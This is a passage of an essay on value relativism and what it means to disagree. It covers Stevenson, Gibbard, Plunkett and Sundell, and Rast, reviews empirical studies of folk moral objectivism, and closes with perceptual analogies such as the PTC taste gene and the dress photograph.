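The table compares how the accounts treat the lioness's claim "A catch would be good" and the antelope's claim "A catch would not be good". It includes two versions of the dispositional theory and a theory on which the animals' beliefs concern the same proposition, but each belief is assessed only by its holder's standards.

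| Account of "good" | Same content? | Can both be true? | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to the speaker's standards | No | Yes | No |
| Dispositional, "we" includes both animals | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dispositional, "we" means the speaker's own kind | No | Yes | No |
| Fixed reference, different for each species | No | Yes | No |
| Shared proposition, holder's standards count | Yes | Yes, each by its holder's standards | Only in that neither could adopt the other's belief and keep their own |
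| Shared proposition, assessor's standards count | Yes | Not for any one assessor | Yes, though neither need be at fault |

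## Disagreement as a conflict of attitudes, plans or standards

Contrary to the lost-disagreement objection, people can disagree even when they can accept each other's claims. Suppose two friends have arranged to have dinner together, and one wants to go to a restaurant the other dislikes. Each can accept everything the other says about the food, the prices and what they prefer, but they still disagree about where to eat. If differences over value are like this, people can disagree about what is good without disputing any fact, even if "good" refers to a different standard for each of them.

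### Stevenson on belief and attitude

The restaurant example comes from an essay by the American philosopher Charles Stevenson, in his collection *Facts and Values* (1963). Stevenson says that two people disagree in belief when their beliefs can't both be true and neither person is content to leave the other's unchallenged, as when two doctors have different theories of what caused an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes, or favours less, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude unchanged.

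As Stevenson points out, people can hold opposed beliefs about attitudes without disagreeing in attitude. If you think most voters will support a new tax and I think they won't, we disagree in belief, but we might both hate the tax.

He thinks most ethical arguments involve both kinds of disagreement, but that the disagreement in attitude determines what is relevant and when the argument is over. Suppose a union says a company ought to pay its workers more, and the company says it shouldn't. They may disagree about how far the cost of living has risen. But if the company points out that wages were much lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change what either side wants now. If the company comes to favor paying more, the union will stop arguing about the cost of living, even if they never settle the figures. If they settle all the figures and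 still want different wages, neither will think the argument is over.

On this view, facts can resolve a disagreement over value only if learning them changes what people want. Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms*, describes two people deciding how to spend an evening. One wants to go to the cinema and mentions that a Garbo film is showing. The other prefers the symphony and replies that Toscanini is conducting. Each hopes the new fact will change what the other wants, and it may. But Stevenson also imagines a poor, unemployed man and a rich man arguing about whether a public dole would be good. They could agree on all its consequences and still disagree because of their social positions and self-interest. He thinks no rational method would settle such a disagreement, although one person can sometimes change another's temperament by describing the sufferings of the poor movingly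 enough.

Stevenson used his distinction to answer Moore, who had argued that if "This is right" only meant "I approve of this", people who disputed whether an action was right would never differ in opinion. Stevenson replied that "differ in opinion" is ambiguous. It can mean having beliefs that can't both be true. The definition does imply that these people don't differ in that sense, but it is far from obvious that they do. If the phrase instead covers every kind of disagreement, they obviously do differ, and the definition is consistent with this because one of them approves of the action and the other doesn't.

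He concedes that the definition is misleading as it stands, because it suggests that the two people are only telling each other how they feel. He therefore adds that words like "right" and "good" have an emotive meaning, a tendency to express and arouse feelings, which suits them for influencing people. A mother who tells her children "we all like to be neat" is trying to make this true rather than reporting that it is, and "It's a good thing to be neat" would have much the same effect.

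Moore had also objected that on such a definition the same action could be both right and wrong, since one person might truly call it right and another wrong. Stevenson answers that this confuses one speaker with another. If the lioness truly says that a catch would be good, we can infer that she approves of a catch, but not that a catch would be good, because in saying that we would be speaking of our own approval. So this kind of relativist never has to say that a catch would be both good and bad.

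Stevenson's theory has more trouble explaining changes of mind. If someone calls an action right today and says tomorrow that it was wrong, Stevenson thinks we can treat the two statements as compatible, because each is about the speaker's attitude at the time of speaking. He says they seem incompatible because the later statement undoes the influence of the earlier one. But someone who approved of slavery and never told anyone had no influence to undo, and after a change of heart would still say that the earlier view was wrong.

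Tersman notes that relativists can borrow Stevenson's account of disagreement by holding that a person's moral standards consist of attitudes, so that two people's claims can both be true while their attitudes clash. But relativists who explain disagreement entirely by attitudes may seem to have little reason left to say that value judgements are beliefs. One possible reason is that people can be wrong about what is good relative to them, like Santayana's child who mistakes poison for food.

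### Attitudes that cannot both be satisfied

Stevenson summarizes his distinction by saying that opposed beliefs can't both be true and opposed attitudes can't both be satisfied. This suggests a *test of joint satisfaction*: two attitudes conflict if and only if they can't both be satisfied. Two people's desires therefore conflict when the things they want can't both happen. Sometimes logic rules this out, as with a catch and an escape, and sometimes only the circumstances do. The two friends could eat at different restaurants, and their desires conflict only because they also want to eat together.

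Unlike Stevenson's own definition, the test doesn't require anyone to want to change anyone else's attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* reports that the philosopher Michael Ridge calls this simpler view "Stevensonian", to distinguish it from Stevenson's, and that it has been the more influential of the two. On this view, people can disagree without having heard of each other. MacFarlane's example is the ancient Greeks and Indians, who disagreed about whether to burn or bury the dead before travellers told them of each other's customs. The encyclopedia suggests that Stevenson would have accepted this, but was more interested in the activity of disagreeing than in the state of disagreement.

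MacFarlane also describes a looser relation, in which neither person could coherently adopt the other's attitude without giving up their own. Suppose Jane's first choice of partner is Bob, and Bob's is Jane. Jane can't coherently adopt Bob's preference and keep her own, but by the test of joint satisfaction their preferences don't conflict, because they can both have what they want.

The lioness and the antelope do conflict by this test, since a catch rules out an escape.

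People with different tastes in food usually don't conflict. In *How to Canberra-plan disagreement*, Wyatt imagines two diners choosing a side dish, one of whom prefers natto (fermented soya beans) to kimchi, while the other prefers kimchi. Each diner's preference is only about what they eat themselves, so they can order one of each. Wyatt thinks their tastes remain compatible even if they want to eat together and have to choose between a Japanese restaurant that serves natto and a Korean one that serves kimchi, and that they might choose fairly by taking turns. They may still want to go to different restaurants that evening, as Stevenson's friends do, but then the conflict is between their plans for the evening, not their tastes.

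The two tennis players are harder to classify. Each would say "I want to win", so in one sense they have the same desire. But each would be satisfied only by their own win. Since the test is about what would satisfy people's desires, it implies that the players conflict.

### Rivals with nothing to disagree about

It is odd to say the tennis players disagree, because it is hard to say what about. They agree that both want to win, that both have good reason to, and that only one can. Neither thinks the other is mistaken to try.

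Stevenson's own definition explains this only in part. It covers most cases, because players aren't usually trying to change each other's attitudes. The favourite might be disappointed if the underdog stopped caring about the result. But some players do try to make their opponents lose heart, and a player who succeeded would not have won an argument.

Wyatt makes a related point about someone who both wants to propose to a wealthy but emotionally exhausting partner and wants not to. These desires can't both be satisfied, but we would say that the person is conflicted, not that they disagree with themselves. The two tennis players don't seem to disagree either, which suggests that the lack of a second person isn't the whole explanation.

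The friends choosing a restaurant are trying to decide together where to eat. The players have no shared question to answer, because the match will determine who wins, and neither is proposing an answer for both to accept. The men arguing about the dole could be in either position. They are rivals if the poor man only wants the money and the rich man only wants to keep his, but they disagree if each is saying what the government should do.

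Wyatt proposes another test, which he offers only for disagreements about taste. We remove the person from each preference, so that the diner's preference that *she* eat natto becomes a preference for eating natto rather than kimchi. We then ask whether anyone could coherently have both preferences for themselves. Nobody could prefer natto to kimchi and also kimchi to natto, so by this test the diners disagree. The tennis players would not disagree, because without the names they both prefer winning to losing. The lioness and the antelope would not disagree either, because one animal can want both to catch its prey and to escape its predators, as a fox does when it hunts mice and runs from wolves. Wyatt's test therefore gives the opposite result from joint satisfaction in all three cases.

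### Disagreement in plan

Allan Gibbard, in *Thinking How to Live* (2003), develops Stevenson's idea by replacing attitudes with plans. On his view, to conclude that something is the thing to do in a situation is to plan to do it if one is ever in that situation. We can make plans for situations we will never face, including that of another person, with that person's body, tastes and history. Two people disagree in plan when they plan incompatible things for the same situation.

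Two spectators are watching an Olympic tennis final. On a crucial point, the ball brushes the underdog's racket on its way out of court, so the underdog has lost the point, but the umpire doesn't notice. One spectator thinks the thing to do in the underdog's place is to own up, and the other thinks it is to keep quiet. Neither will ever play in an Olympic final, so their plans will never interfere with each other. They still disagree, and Gibbard can explain why. One plans to own up and the other plans to keep quiet in exactly the same situation.

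The lioness and the antelope need not disagree in this way. If they could make plans, both might plan to stalk if they were the lioness and to run if they were the antelope. They would then have the same plans, even though carrying them out would set them against each other. The tennis players could both plan to try to win, whichever player they were. The diners could both plan to order whatever they liked best, since a diner's situation includes that diner's tastes.

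| | Can both get what they want? | Could one individual have both preferences? | Do they disagree in plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lioness and antelope | No | Yes, as a fox does | Not if both would stalk as the lioness and run as the antelope |
| Diners with different tastes | Yes | No | Not if both would order whatever they liked best |
| Tennis players | No | Yes, it is the same preference | Not if both would try to win as either player |
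| Spectators who differ about owning up | Yes | No | Yes |

The tennis players have conflicting desires but don't disagree, while the spectators disagree even though they can both carry out their plans. If these verdicts are right, a conflict between attitudes that can't both be satisfied is neither sufficient nor necessary for disagreement.

Plans are about what to do, but we can extend them to value by treating the judgement that something is good as a plan to favour it. This agrees with Cullity's verdict that the two parents don't disagree, since each can plan to celebrate if their own child gets the job. They would disagree only if they planned to favour different outcomes if they were in the same position, such as that of a stranger with no child in the running. The two people who differ over violent pornography probably disagree in this way, because neither is speaking only for people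 in a particular position.

A critic may ask why people who plan differently for the same situation disagree, rather than just having different plans. Gibbard answers that anyone who makes plans must be able to return to their own earlier decisions and accept or reject them, and that people who think together about how to live treat each other's decisions in the same way. This explains disagreement between friends or fellow citizens well. It is less convincing for people who have no interest in thinking together, and a relativist could say that their plans merely differ.

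### Arguing about which standard to use

People with different standards may still disagree about which standard to use. In R. M. Hare's example, a missionary who uses the word "good" to commend people who are meek and gentle arrives on an island where people use it to commend those who collect many scalps. Since they obviously disagree, Hare inferred that the word means the same to all of them. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, reject both the stereotype in the example and the inference. The missionary and the islanders could mean different things by "good" and still disagree about what it ought to mean.

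Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation. The speakers use a word in different ways, and each recommends a way of using it just by using it. They needn't mention the word or realise that they are negotiating its use. Landrum discusses whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete, which people could go on disputing even if they knew everything relevant about him. The question would matter if, for instance, a newspaper were choosing the greatest athletes of the century. What we call good matters much more, because the word helps communities decide whom to honour and imitate. If the islanders stopped calling people who collect scalps good, they would probably collect fewer.

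On this account, two people can disagree even if each can accept the other's claim. Plunkett and Sundell understand disagreement as a conflict between people's attitudes, including their beliefs, desires and plans, regardless of whether or how they express it in words. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth and one of its inhabitants could refer to different properties by "right" and still disagree about which property should guide their conduct. Plunkett and Sundell think many disputes about value, though not necessarily all, are like this, and that we therefore can't infer from a disagreement that the speakers mean the same thing.

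But if the missionary and the islanders disagree about how they *should* use "good", they may also mean different things by "should". They would then need a further dispute about how to use "should", and so on. Plunkett and Sundell recognise that basic terms such as "ought", and perhaps "good" itself, need separate treatment. Their broad notion of disagreement suggests a way to end the regress, because the parties could have conflicting plans for using a word without conflicting beliefs about how they should use it. But this works only if conflicting plans amount to disagreement, and rivals can have conflicting plans without disagreeing.

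In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Rast accepts that some disputes about value are about words. But he thinks Plunkett and Sundell get the direction of justification wrong when they say that speakers negotiate the best use of a word on the basis of its existing social role. He proposes that speakers share only a minimal core meaning, which serves mainly to help them coordinate their behaviour.

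The lioness and the antelope share no question about standards. They have no common practice of praising, blaming or deciding, and what they call good doesn't affect what happens to either of them. If the antelope persuaded the lioness to use "good" for whatever keeps antelopes alive, she could agree that catching him would be bad and still go on stalking him.

But how they used the word "good" would matter to both of them if a park warden were deciding whether to put a fence between them and had promised to do whatever they agreed was good. They might still only be bargaining, each pressing for the use that served its own interests, as the tennis players might if they had to agree on a court surface. To disagree about which standard was right, they would have to think there was some reason for a standard besides the fact that it favoured them.

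### Better-making properties and how to weigh them

A realist can say that the features of things themselves count in favour of a standard. Rast (2024), in *Better-Making Properties and the Objectivity of Value Disagreement*, defends a "light" realism of this kind. A property is better-making, for a given value and a given pair of things, if one thing's having it and the other's lacking it is enough to make the first better by that value. For example, one kitchen knife may be better than another because it is sharper, and its being sharper doesn't depend on what anyone believes. If a shopper prefers a knife because she mistakenly thinks it is cheaper, she will say, on learning the real price, that she misjudged the knife, not that her values have changed.

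However, two people can agree on all the better-making properties and still disagree about which thing is better overall. Suppose knife A scores 5 for sharpness and 3 for its handle, and knife B scores 3 for sharpness and 5 for its handle. If we add the scores, the knives tie at 8. A cook who counts sharpness double gets 13 for A and 11 for B. A cook who counts the handle double gets 11 for A and 13 for B. Rast treats sharpness and handle quality as separate values, and allows that one may outweigh the other, that they may balance, or that there may be no overall comparison.

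The hunt has the same structure. Both animals could accept that a catch is better in one respect, because it feeds the lioness, and that an escape is better in another, because the antelope survives. The open question is how to weigh the lioness's meal against the antelope's life. If there is a correct way to do this, and the animals disagree about which outcome is better overall, at least one of them is mistaken. If there is no correct way, neither outcome is better overall. But that would be true for both animals, so it would not make goodness relative.

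Rast thinks we should choose between rival ways of weighing values as we choose between theories in other fields, by asking which is most coherent, explains the most and fits best with our other beliefs. Rast also thinks that if we have no good justification for a claim about value, we should assume there is no such value, just as we assume no teapot is orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars.

A relativist can accept much of this. It is a fact that one knife is sharper than another, but a parent choosing a toy knife for a toddler will think the sharper one is worse. So the fact that a property is objective doesn't show that having it makes something objectively better. Coherence and explanatory power also may not tell us how to weigh the lioness's meal against the antelope's life, since theories that weigh them differently might be equally coherent.

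Rast argues that we can't solve this problem by saying that whatever someone wants more is better for them. If I get what I wanted and it turns out badly, I still wanted it, but I will say it was never better for me. This is a good argument against identifying what is better with what someone wants at the time. It doesn't apply to Lewis's theory, which is based on what we would value if we fully imagined it, or to Santayana's, which is based on a creature's constitution.

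Rast also denies that a comparison based only on someone's preferences is a comparison of value. If Alice says that chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, and Bob prefers vanilla, Rast thinks they don't disagree. He would presumably say the same about the hunt if the lioness ranks a catch first only because she is hungry. His claim that disagreements about value are about facts is easier to maintain partly because he doesn't count such cases as disagreements about value.

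These replies require the parties to share different things. By the test of joint satisfaction, they need only live in a world where they can't both get what they want, as the lioness and the antelope do. Stevenson's disagreement in attitude also requires each to care what the other wants. For Gibbard, they need a situation that both can plan for, even if only one of them is in it. For Plunkett and Sundell, parties to a dispute over a standard need a word whose use matters to both. For Rast, the parties need a value by which both are comparing the same things. The two men arguing about the dole could meet all these conditions, because they can imagine each other's position and they live under the same government.

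## What people say when asked whether both sides can be right

The arguments for relativism and the replies to them depend on what ordinary speakers would say. The argument from opposed aims relies on the impression that neither the lioness nor the antelope is mistaken, and the lost-disagreement objection on the impression that people with different standards often disagree. Philosophers have mostly trusted their own impressions on these points, but over the past two decades or so, researchers have also tested them by describing two parties with opposite opinions and asking people whether both could be right.

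### Facts, morals and taste

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements of four kinds. These were factual (Boston is further north than Los Angeles), ethical (robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad), conventional (wearing pajamas and a bath robe to a seminar is wrong behaviour) and about taste (Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton). The students said how strongly they agreed with each statement, and whether it was true, false or an opinion.

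The experimenter then picked five statements on which the student had a firm view, and said that someone else disagreed. The student could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was mistaken, that the student might be the mistaken one, or "other". Goodwin and Darley scored the two answers together, giving 3 if the student called a statement true or false and also thought that one party was mistaken, 2 for only one of these, and 1 for neither. The average was 2.91 for factual statements, 2.56 for ethical ones, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for taste.

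A second experiment, with 76 people, replaced the question about truth and opinion with "can there be a correct answer as to whether this statement is true?" The averages were 2.70, 2.60, 1.97 and 1.43, so people now treated ethical statements as about as objective as factual ones. This may be partly because most participants saw a factual statement about human evolution instead of the one about Boston. The top score went to 70% of responses to ethical statements, compared with 50% in the first experiment.

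Answers also varied widely by topic. In the second experiment, 83% thought there could be a correct answer about robbing the bank, but only 17% thought so about whether assisted death is permissible. According to Moss (2025), research suggests that people treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative, and that they differ over which are which. *Exploring Metaethical Commitments* (2014), by Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo, also reports that judgements vary considerably with the moral claim.

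Most of these statements are about what is wrong or permissible, and people may think differently about what is good. The participants agreed that an anonymous donation is good about as strongly as they agreed that the robbery is bad, but only about half thought there could be a correct answer about the donation. Beebe reports that Goodwin and Darley also found, in a 2012 study, that people treated condemnations of wrongdoing as more objective than statements about good or exemplary actions. Experiments about murder and robbery may therefore exaggerate how objective people take goodness to be.

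### Judges from further away

Goodwin and Darley's participants had to imagine disagreeing with someone much like themselves. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues argue in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011) that this could hide a belief in relativism. If one person says that January is a winter month and another denies it, we will probably say that one of them is wrong, unless we realize that they might live in different hemispheres.

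Researchers asked 223 students at Baruch College in New York to consider two acts: a man kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and a man stabs a passerby to test a new knife. The students were to imagine that a classmate thought each act was wrong and another person thought it was permissible. For a third of the students, the other person was an ordinary student at their college. For another third, it was a Mamilon, a member of an isolated Amazonian tribe with a warrior culture. For the rest, it was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

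The students rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statement that because the two judgements differed, "at least one of them must be wrong." The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. So students tended to think that at least one party had to be wrong when both came from their own college, and that both could be right when one was an alien. Answers varied widely in every group, with standard deviations of more than 2 points.

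Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the hunt because it includes the Pentars, who resemble Yudkowsky's Pebblesorters. But the classmate and the Pentar are judging what one stranger did to another and have no stake in it, while the lioness and the antelope are judging an event that will feed the lioness and kill the antelope.

Sarkissian and colleagues ran five more studies to rule out other explanations. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, among 151 students in Singapore. It also appeared when 61 students in South Carolina answered about all three judges side by side, with averages of 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7, so people seem to stand by the difference once they notice it. The participants were not relativists about everything. When a classmate and a Mamilon disagreed about a moral case, such as whether it was wrong to rob the Red Cross to pay for a holiday, the average was 3.3. It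 was 5.5 when they disagreed about whether pasta grows on trees or whether Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter.

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suggest that people may instead be assuming that the alien has misunderstood the stabbing and takes it for a ritual or a punishment. The two judges would then have different acts in mind, and both could be right without morality being relative. Sousa and colleagues repeated the experiment with 615 American adults and got the same pattern, though with higher averages of 5.8, 4.9 and 4.3. They also asked whether the second judge understood that the victim didn't want to be harmed. Agreement fell from 5.7 for the American to 4.5 for the Mamilon and 3.4 for the Pentar. People who assumed less understanding were less likely to say that someone must be mistaken, but this explained only part of the difference between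 the judges.

In a further study, 238 people read that Dylan's counterpart had stabbed an innocent person against their will, that an American condemned this, and that a Pentar thought it was not wrong. Participants could answer that only the American was correct, that both were correct, or that there was no truth of the matter.

| What the Pentars are like | Only the American is correct | Both are correct | No truth of the matter |
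|---|---|---|---|
| They feel pain and understand that people hate being stabbed | 74% | 6% | 19% |
| They feel no pain but understand that people hate being stabbed | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| They neither feel pain nor understand this | 48% | 34% | 18% |

The lioness and the antelope agree on every fact, so the Pentars who understand what stabbing does to people are a better match for them than those who don't. Most people thought only one party was correct in that case, so a relativist can't assume that common sense lets both sides be right whenever they agree on the facts but have different aims. But Sousa and colleagues' hypothesis is only about harm that people regard as unjust, and nearly all their participants thought the stabbing was unjust. Few people would say a lioness treats an antelope unjustly by catching it, so the result may not carry over to the hunt.

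### Disagreeing without anyone being incorrect

Someone who thinks both parties could be right might still think they disagree. Khoo and Knobe (2018), in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, tested this with the story of Dylan and his knife. Depending on the version, Sam, a Mamilon or a Pentar says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong. An American called Jim overhears and says that Dylan did do something wrong.

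In Khoo and Knobe's first experiment, with 248 people, Jim began his reply with "No". Some participants rated whether it was appropriate for him to reject the other speaker's claim this way, and others rated whether at least one of the two judgements must be incorrect. When the other speaker was a Pentar, the average ratings were 5.4 for rejection and 3.8 for incorrectness. In the second, with 521 people, they left out the "No" and asked directly whether the two speakers disagreed. The table shows these results beside the earlier ones.

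| Average agreement, from 1 to 7 | American | Mamilon | Pentar |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least one must be wrong" (Sarkissian and colleagues, first study) | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| "At least one must be mistaken" (Sousa and colleagues, first study) | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| "At least one must be incorrect" (Khoo and Knobe, second experiment) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| "They disagree" (Khoo and Knobe, second experiment) | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

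When two people disagree about a moral question, many philosophers infer that their claims contradict each other. The lost-disagreement objection depends on this inference, which is why the gap between the last two rows matters. If people say that Jim and the Pentar disagree but doubt that either must be incorrect, they aren't using "disagree" in the way the objection requires. A relativist could then accept that both claims are true and explain the disagreement in another way, for instance as a conflict of attitudes.

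Khoo and Knobe suggest that speakers disagree when they make incompatible proposals about what to take for granted in their conversation, much as "Let's get a coffee" conflicts with "No, let's get a beer." Jim and the Pentar might disagree in this way even if each claim is true by its speaker's standards.

The gap is also awkward for MacFarlane's relativism, which says that people assess others' claims by the standards they hold themselves. Almost all participants in these experiments will think stabbing a passerby is wrong. The Pentar's claim is inaccurate by their standards, so they should firmly agree that at least one party is incorrect, but on average they don't.

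This evidence has some weaknesses. Each participant answered only one of the two questions, so the experiments don't show that any one person would say both that the speakers disagree and that neither has to be incorrect. The gap was about 0.6 even when both speakers were American, which suggests that the wording accounts for part of it. It grew to 1.6 for the Pentar, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance. Sousa and colleagues' criticism also applies, because people who think the Pentar has misunderstood the stabbing might still find it natural for Jim to object.

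The third experiment makes it less likely that wording explains everything. Among 299 people, rejection averaged 5.1 and incorrectness 3.7 when the Pentar was talking about Dylan. When the Pentar said that Napoleon went into battle on a helicopter, rejection averaged 5.6 and incorrectness 5.2. The difference in the Napoleon case was not statistically significant, so people seem to separate disagreement from error more readily in the moral case.

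### Beauty

Hume and Kant both thought that common sense treats judgements of beauty as more than reports of personal preference. Hume said that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton would seem as absurd as saying that a molehill is as high as a mountain. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum*, tested this claim about common sense with 2,392 people in 19 countries. They asked each person to describe something they found very beautiful, then imagine meeting someone who didn't find it beautiful at all.

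Only 7% said that just one of the two was correct. Another 41% said both were correct, and 52% said neither was, because it made no sense to talk about correctness in this situation. The first answer was the least common in every region, although it ranged from 4.8% in Europe to 22% in South and Southeast Asia. East Asians most often said both were correct (54%), while South Americans most often said neither was (69%). Even among respondents who had chosen to specialise in philosophy, only 17% said that just one side was correct.

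This counts against the idea that people automatically treat opposed evaluations as contradictions. It doesn't clearly support relativism, though, because a relativist should say that both people are correct, and the most common answer was that neither was. That answer is closer to the view that calling something beautiful expresses an attitude rather than a claim that could be true or false.

The question may also have favoured tolerant answers. Someone who wouldn't call a stranger mistaken for disliking their favourite sunset might still insist that Milton was a better poet than Ogilby. People can believe that there is no disputing about taste and still argue about whether a film is good, and it isn't obvious whether their stated belief or their arguments are the better guide to what they mean by "beautiful".

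### What the questions measure

In *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) doubt that such questions measure beliefs about objectivity. One problem is that people with very different theories can choose the same answer. A cultural relativist, who thinks that an act is right if the relevant culture approves of it, could agree with a realist that one of two Princeton students is mistaken, because both students belong to the same culture. The same problem affects Sousa and colleagues' experiment. A realist would say about the stabbing that "only the American is correct", but MacFarlane's theory predicts the same answer from anyone who judges the Pentar by their own standards.

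Asking whether a statement is true, or could have a correct answer, isn't much better, because someone who thinks moral truths depend on people's attitudes can still call a moral statement true. In Goodwin and Darley's first experiment, students called conventional statements true more often than ethical ones (55% against 37%), though they presumably didn't think the rules of the road exist independently of what anyone thinks.

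People may also answer a different question from the one the researchers intended. When they call a statement about stem cell research "true" or a person "correct", they may only mean that they agree. Some may have no view about objectivity and choose whichever answer sounds most reasonable.

These worries matter more because different methods give different results. In Pölzler and Wright's *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2019), which offered people descriptions of several theories of morality, 87% of responses to abstract questions and 92% of responses to concrete ones rejected objectivity. In Goodwin and Darley's second experiment, 70% of responses to ethical statements received the highest score for objectivity. Pölzler and Wright acknowledge that their design may have inflated the number of people who rejected objectivity, because it offered more ways to reject it than to accept it.

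The main problem is working out what people meant by their answers, which repeating an experiment doesn't show. Pölzler and Wright report that later researchers using Goodwin and Darley's questions found similar variation between moral issues, and that others replicated Sarkissian and colleagues' experiment with both children and adults.

### From use to truth

If researchers can settle what people mean by their answers, the answers are evidence about what words like "wrong" and "disagree" mean. Khoo and Knobe illustrate this with two imaginary people in different places. One says, "The speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second," and the other says, "The speed of light here is not 186,000 miles per second." English speakers who know no physics might say that both could be right. They would be mistaken about light, but their answer would show that they understood the word "here".

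In the same way, if people say that both Jim and the Pentar could be right, this may show that they use "wrong" in a way that leaves room for different standards, but not that there are different standards by which both are right. Realists also couldn't prove their case by showing that everyone thinks one party must be wrong, because everyone might share a false belief about value.

Some philosophers argue more modestly that if morality seems objective to most people, we have some reason to believe that it is, unless we find a better reason to doubt it. The experiments make it hard for either side to use this argument, because how objective morality seems to people depends on the example and the question. Pölzler and Wright also cite evidence that people give more objectivist answers when they think more people share their opinion or when they more strongly want to punish someone, and wanting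 to punish someone is not evidence about whether the wrongness of the act depends on a standpoint.

The comparison with the seasons has the same limit. An American and an Australian can both be right about whether January is a winter month, but we know this from the earth's tilt, not from surveying Americans and Australians.

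## How perceivers can differ, and which difference value resembles

The American and the Australian differ over January only because they live in different places. Santayana had the same kind of case in mind when he compared good and bad with left and right. But people also perceive differently because their bodies differ, or because one of them is mistaken. Whether both can be right depends on why they differ, so anyone who compares value with perception needs to say which kind of difference they mean.

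### Position

From the Earth, the sun and the moon look about the same size. Full Fact's *The sun and the moon are not the same size* explains that the sun is about 400 times wider than the moon and also about 400 times further away. How wide a distant object looks depends on its width divided by its distance, so the two factors of 400 cancel out. To an astronaut halfway to the moon, the moon would look twice as wide as it does from the ground, while the sun would look almost the same. The astronaut would say that the moon looks bigger than the sun, someone on the ground would say that it doesn't, and both would be right. Full Fact was correcting social media posts whose writers were right that the sun and the moon look the same size from Earth, but wrongly inferred that they really are the same size and equally far away.

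In his lecture on objectivity, Sen discusses the remark that the moon looks small from where the speaker is standing. The remark depends on the speaker's position, but anyone who stood there could confirm it. It is consistent with what we know about the moon's mass, and with the moon having looked big enough to Neil Armstrong when he stepped onto it. Sen calls such observations positionally objective. He contrasts them with views formed without looking, such as a sincere racist's belief that some race has terrible defects of character, and with observations that other people can't reproduce from the same position.

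Sen thinks that we always observe from some position, and that what Thomas Nagel called "the view from nowhere" has to be put together from views from somewhere. Sen calls the result trans-positional. Some positions may count for more than others when we combine them. Suppose you toss a fair coin, look at it and cover it with your palm. I should treat heads and tails as equally likely, and so should anyone else who can't see the coin. My estimate is objective from my position, but yours is a better guide to how the coin landed, and I would adopt it if you lifted your hand.

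A view can therefore be a reasonable response to someone's position and still be a poor guide to the truth. When Sen gave his lecture in 1992, people in the Indian state of Kerala could expect to live more than 70 years, compared with 57 for India as a whole, but they also reported far more illness than people in any other state. They had more schooling and saw doctors more often, which made them both healthier and more aware of being ill. Sen gives a similar explanation of why rural Indian women, when asked, rarely said that they were treated unfairly, although they did systematically worse than men in literacy and mortality. Their position explained this view, which in turn helped to keep them disadvantaged. So explaining how a standpoint produced an evaluation doesn't show that the evaluation is correct, even relative to that standpoint.

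Whether an observation is positionally objective depends on what we count as part of the observer's position. Sen imagines a terrified person who mistakes someone's rolled umbrella for a gun. If the position includes the terror, anyone in that position might see a gun, and the observation is positionally objective, but it isn't if the position is only looking at an umbrella in good light. Sen accepts that we can make any observation positionally objective by including enough about the observer. But then the distinction between position, constitution and error disappears. To keep it, we can limit a person's position to what they could exchange with someone else while keeping the same body and beliefs, such as where they are standing or how they are related to other people.

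### Constitution

Taking up someone else's position doesn't always give you their experience. In 1931 Arthur Fox, a chemist at DuPont, was pouring powdered phenylthiocarbamide (PTC) when some blew into the air. A colleague complained of a bitter taste, but Fox, who was closer to the powder, tasted nothing.

About 70% of people find PTC bitter, and most of the rest taste nothing. Non-tasters make up about 3% of people in parts of West Africa and more than 40% in parts of India. In 2003 the geneticist Dennis Drayna and colleagues found that differences in TAS2R38, a gene for one of the tongue's bitter-taste receptors, accounted for between 55% and 85% of the variation in people's sensitivity to PTC. The gene has two common versions, whose receptors differ in three amino acids, and people who inherit two copies of the non-taster version usually can't taste PTC at ordinary concentrations.

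It seems best to say that PTC is bitter to tasters and tasteless to non-tasters, because no further discovery about the chemical or the gene could show that one group was right about its taste. Tasting bitterness is useful, since many bitter things are poisonous, including PTC in a large enough dose, but that doesn't show that non-tasters miss a bitterness in PTC as deaf people miss sounds. Being bitter isn't the same as being poisonous, and a label on the bottle would warn non-tasters just as well. Letting the majority decide has a different problem, which the philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out in the 1960s. If non-tasters replaced tasters over the generations, we would end up calling PTC tasteless, although the chemical hadn't changed. People in either group can still make mistakes, for example if a non-taster insists that PTC tastes of nothing to everybody.

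### Error

In February 2015 a photograph of a blue and black dress became famous because people couldn't agree on the dress's colours. The vision scientists Rosa Lafer-Sousa, Katherine Hermann and Bevil Conway asked 1,401 people to describe it. Of these, 57% said it was blue and black, 30% white and gold, 11% blue and brown, and 2% something else.

The leading explanation is that people's visual systems corrected the photograph's colours for different kinds of lighting. A white shirt reflects bluish light in the shade and yellowish light under a lamp, but it looks white in both places because the visual system corrects for the colour of the light. The photograph contains few clues to the lighting. People whose visual systems correct for bluish shadow see white and gold, while those whose visual systems correct for yellowish light see blue and black. In a later survey of more than 13,000 people,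 the psychologist Pascal Wallisch found that those who thought the dress was in shadow were more likely to see it as white and gold.

Anyone who believed the dress was white was mistaken, and could find this out by looking at it in a shop. Their position didn't cause the mistake, because people looking at the same screen gave different answers, and there was nothing wrong with their eyes. Many people still see the photograph as white and gold after they learn the truth, even though they now agree with everyone else about the dress.

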